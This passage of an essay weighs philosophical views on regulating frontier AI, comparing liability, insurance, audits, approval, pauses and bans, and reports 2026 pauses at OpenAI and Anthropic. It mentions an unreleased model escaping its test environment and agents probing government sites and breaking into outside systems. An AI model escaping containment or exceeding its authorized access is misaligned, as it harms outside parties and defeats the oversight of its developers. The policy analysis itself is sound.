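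Restrictions on publishing a model's weights raise the hardest free speech question. Weights are information, and publishing them lets outsiders study the model and use it without the company's permission. They are also a working tool that the developer can't recall. A rule that covers only models with demonstrated dangerous capabilities accounts for both facts. Restrictions also affect users, since a delayed model might have helped them to work, learn or defend a network. Their interests are usually a reason to keep restrictions short and narrow, but not to rule them out, because users can carry on with existing tools while they wait.

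Libertarians also worry that officials could use the power to restrict AI against companies or ideas they dislike. Officials would act on estimates of possible harm, which the accused can't easily disprove, whereas a court judging actual harm can examine what happened to the victim. Legislators can reduce this danger by basing restrictions on things outsiders can check, such as the amount of computing power or the result of a published test. They can also make restrictions expire unless the government produces new evidence, and allow appeals to the courts.

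Abuse is still possible, but the alternative also leaves someone with discretion over other people's lives. When Saunders was at OpenAI, the company planned to let its chief executive decide whether a dangerous model was safe enough to release, and he could overrule its internal safety group. An official with no stake in the product seems a better choice, provided that someone can overrule her too.

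Huemer's *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) presents a more basic conflict between liberty and safety. Huemer, who is sympathetic to libertarianism, expects technology to keep getting more powerful and cheaper while remaining open to misuse. A single person might eventually be able to destroy humanity, and among eight billion people, at least one would want to. He considers restricting only the most dangerous technologies, building defences against them, or watching everybody all the time. Restrictions may miss a danger nobody foresaw, and attack generally takes fewer resources than defence. He dislikes constant surveillance, but ends by asking readers for a better idea.

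His argument doesn't yet justify watching everyone who uses AI. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which only a few companies and governments can afford, so inspectors can check them without entering anyone's home. This may not last. Bostrom warns that by the end of a long pause, people might be able to run superintelligence on consumer hardware, and nobody could govern it then. The same could happen without a pause if chips and algorithms keep improving. Someone who cares about liberty therefore has a reason to support narrow controls on a few companies now, because controls may later have to cover everyone to be effective.

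### Six measures compared

The works defending the four views in the table below are not about frontier AI, so each entry is an inference from the view's principles. "Nozickian" refers to Nozick's theory that people may forbid some risky acts if they compensate anyone the ban disadvantages.

| Measure | Actualist | Ex ante | Contractualist | Nozickian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | Yes, as the main remedy | Yes, but too late for the worst harms | Yes | Yes, where the company can pay |
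| Compulsory insurance | Yes, to make sure that victims get paid | Yes, for harms that money can repair | Yes, if the premiums are a smaller burden than the risk | Disputed |
| Audits | Yes, to find out which harms are likely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval before deployment | Yes, if a serious harm is likely enough | Yes, and the developer must justify the risk | Yes, for serious risks | Yes, with compensation for those it disadvantages |
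| Temporary pause on training | If training is dangerous or later action would fail | If training imposes an unjustified risk | Disputed | Disputed |
| Permanent ban | Only if disaster is very likely | Only if no evidence could ever justify the risk | Probably not | Probably not |

All four views support audits, because an audit costs a company little and restrains nobody who turns out to be harmless. An actualist may think that a dangerous model wrongs nobody until it hurts someone, but she has as much reason as anyone to want audits, because she still needs to know which models are likely to do so.

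### Liability and insurance

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants liability to make AI companies careful. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he compares them to drivers. A driver who has to pay for anyone he hits has a reason not to text at the wheel or make unnecessary trips. Weil thinks American injury law would need some changes to give AI companies the same incentive. His approach suits an actualist because companies pay only after someone has been harmed.

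Saunders objects that liability works only on companies that estimate their risks correctly. He expects the first AI catastrophe to happen because someone miscalculated the danger or didn't believe in it, not because someone understood it and expected to escape payment. A company that sincerely believes its risk is zero has no reason to spend money on precautions, however large the damages would be. Liability is also limited by a company's assets, because once the harm exceeds everything the company owns, a worse disaster costs it nothing more.

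Compulsory insurance partly solves both problems, since an insurer makes its own estimate and can refuse to cover a careless company. It is unclear how well this would work in practice. In a post published by LawAI, a legal research institute, someone who works for one of the new AI insurance companies asks whether such insurers will spread good safety practices or merely help their customers avoid liability.

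The Nozickian entry is disputed because Nozick worried that compulsory insurance punishes people for lacking money. This objection is weaker against a rule that covers only frontier developers, which already spend vast sums on computing. Compulsory insurance seems reasonable on all four views for break-ins like those of 2026, where an insurer could repair or pay for the damage, but it does nothing about extinction, for the reason Soares gives.

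### Approval before deployment

Under Nozick's principle about further decisions, a natural point to intervene is just before release. The finished model can be tested then, and after release the harm may follow without any further choice by the developer. Requiring approval at that point also fits the ex ante view, which puts the burden of justifying a serious risk on whoever imposes it.

The actualist's support for requiring approval depends on how many harmless models it would hold back. Suppose that one model in 100 would cause harm, and that testing delays each model by two months. Catching the dangerous model would then delay the 99 harmless ones by a total of 198 months. She could think this delay well justified to prevent a disaster that kills thousands, but far too long to prevent a leak of email addresses. A regulator who accepts the ex ante view has to make the same comparison,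 so in practice the two would probably approve the same models.

### Pausing training

Whether a government may pause training depends partly on whether the model can reach the internet, as agents did when they broke into outside systems in 2026. A ban on training with internet access is therefore much easier to defend than a ban on all training, and a Nozickian could accept it without giving up his principle about further decisions.

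A Nozickian could accept a broader pause only if waiting would leave outsiders unable to act, for example because someone might steal the finished model or it might escape. How likely these dangers are is a factual question, and a Nozickian who thinks them far-fetched should oppose the pause. If it goes ahead, he would want anyone it disadvantages to be compensated. A company that can still sell its existing models would be worse off but probably not disadvantaged in Nozick's sense.

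Contractualists disagree about people like the woman of 90. If a six-week pause delayed a cure for ageing and disease by six weeks, about seven million people, or about 0.09% of the world's population, would die in the meantime. For the average person, the pause would then be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance that everyone dies by more than about 0.09 percentage points. That is easy to achieve if the present risk is anywhere near Aaronson's 2%, but hard if the risk is already below 0.1%. The oldest and sickest people would still have a stronger complaint against the pause than the average person.

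Bostrom lists many ways a pause could make things worse. It might come so early that people conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. It might drive research to less scrupulous countries, or into military programs if it exempted national security. Enforcing it might require a powerful control apparatus, and a temporary pause could slowly become permanent. He expects the most benefit from a short pause after developers build a very capable system but before they deploy it widely, when they can study the system itself.

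These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, and some of them conflict. A pause with a fixed end is less likely to become permanent, but a rival can wait for it to finish. An agreement between countries would stop research from moving abroad but would need inspectors. Bostrom's argument for pausing late assumes that people could still control the system at that stage, which advocates of an earlier pause doubt.

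### Banning a technology permanently

Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. If so, even they may not support a strictly permanent ban. On the ex ante view, a risk is wrong because nothing justifies it on the present evidence, which could change. A ban that ends when developers show that the technology is safe enough is a strict approval requirement.

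A permanent ban would forbid superintelligence even if it were known to be safe. People with incurable diseases could reasonably reject a principle that denied them treatment to prevent a danger that no longer existed. A Nozickian would add that someone would have to enforce the ban forever, and that the enforcers' power would be at least as worrying as the power they were guarding against.

But Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods. If they are right, building it would be like firing a fully loaded revolver, and actualists would have the same reason to stop it as everyone else. Disagreement about a very long ban is therefore mainly about how likely disaster is. Someone who puts the risk at 95% and someone who puts it at 0.1% will disagree about the ban even if they hold the same theory of rights.

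### The pauses of 2026

AI companies slowed some of their own work in 2026 without a court order. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, after its agents had probed government websites, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*).

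OpenAI resumed on 1 October with its models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company also runs a central system that can stop a model within 35 seconds and blocks every request to the models it covers if the system itself fails. Any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. These measures are close to the narrow restriction on connected training that even a Nozickian could support, except that OpenAI imposed them on itself.

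Anthropic went further in one respect, since it delayed a training run without having had a new accident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pre-training of its next flagship model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News reports that he wanted stronger safeguards first, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Dozens of engineers switched from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security. Saunders had recommended something similar, arguing that a company can't realistically send everyone home but can redirect its staff.

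The delay covers less than the word "pause" suggests, because Anthropic continued smaller research projects. OpenAI also kept releasing models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, says that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, a week before employees of both companies described some unreleased models as harder to control. The employees were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had decided to do either for its whole next generation of models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them, but did not commit the company to doing so.

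The pauses showed that the companies can stop, which weakens the excuse that competition leaves a developer no choice, at least for a delay of some weeks. Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove its risks, so a rule covering only public releases would miss part of the danger. Neither company conceded that it had violated anyone's rights or that outsiders are entitled to a pause. A company can have other reasons to pause, such as protecting its reputation, so pausing doesn't amount to admitting that its earlier work wronged anyone.

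Amodei's proposals for federal law are a larger concession than the delay. He wants companies to assess risks before each new training run and before they use a model internally. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could forbid the release of any that were too dangerous. He argues that only a law can make all companies comply. By Saunders' account, Anthropic successfully opposed the creation of a new state agency in 2024 under a California bill that was later vetoed, and defended relying on liability alone. Under that approach, sceptics of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it, at their own peril. Saunders answered that they would be putting other people at risk too, and Amodei now seems to accept this in his proposals.

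OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by proposing flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people a system may become. Because these limits would restrict capability, they could apply before anyone had shown that a particular system was harmful. Both companies might benefit from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. That is a reason to examine the details but not to dismiss the idea, since a rule can protect people regardless of its sponsors' motives.

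Unless a legislature acts first, Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its safeguards are good enough to resume. An actualist could accept this if the company judges well. On the ex ante view, people have a claim against unjustified risk whether or not the company respects it, and a pause the company can end whenever it likes gives them no way to enforce that claim.
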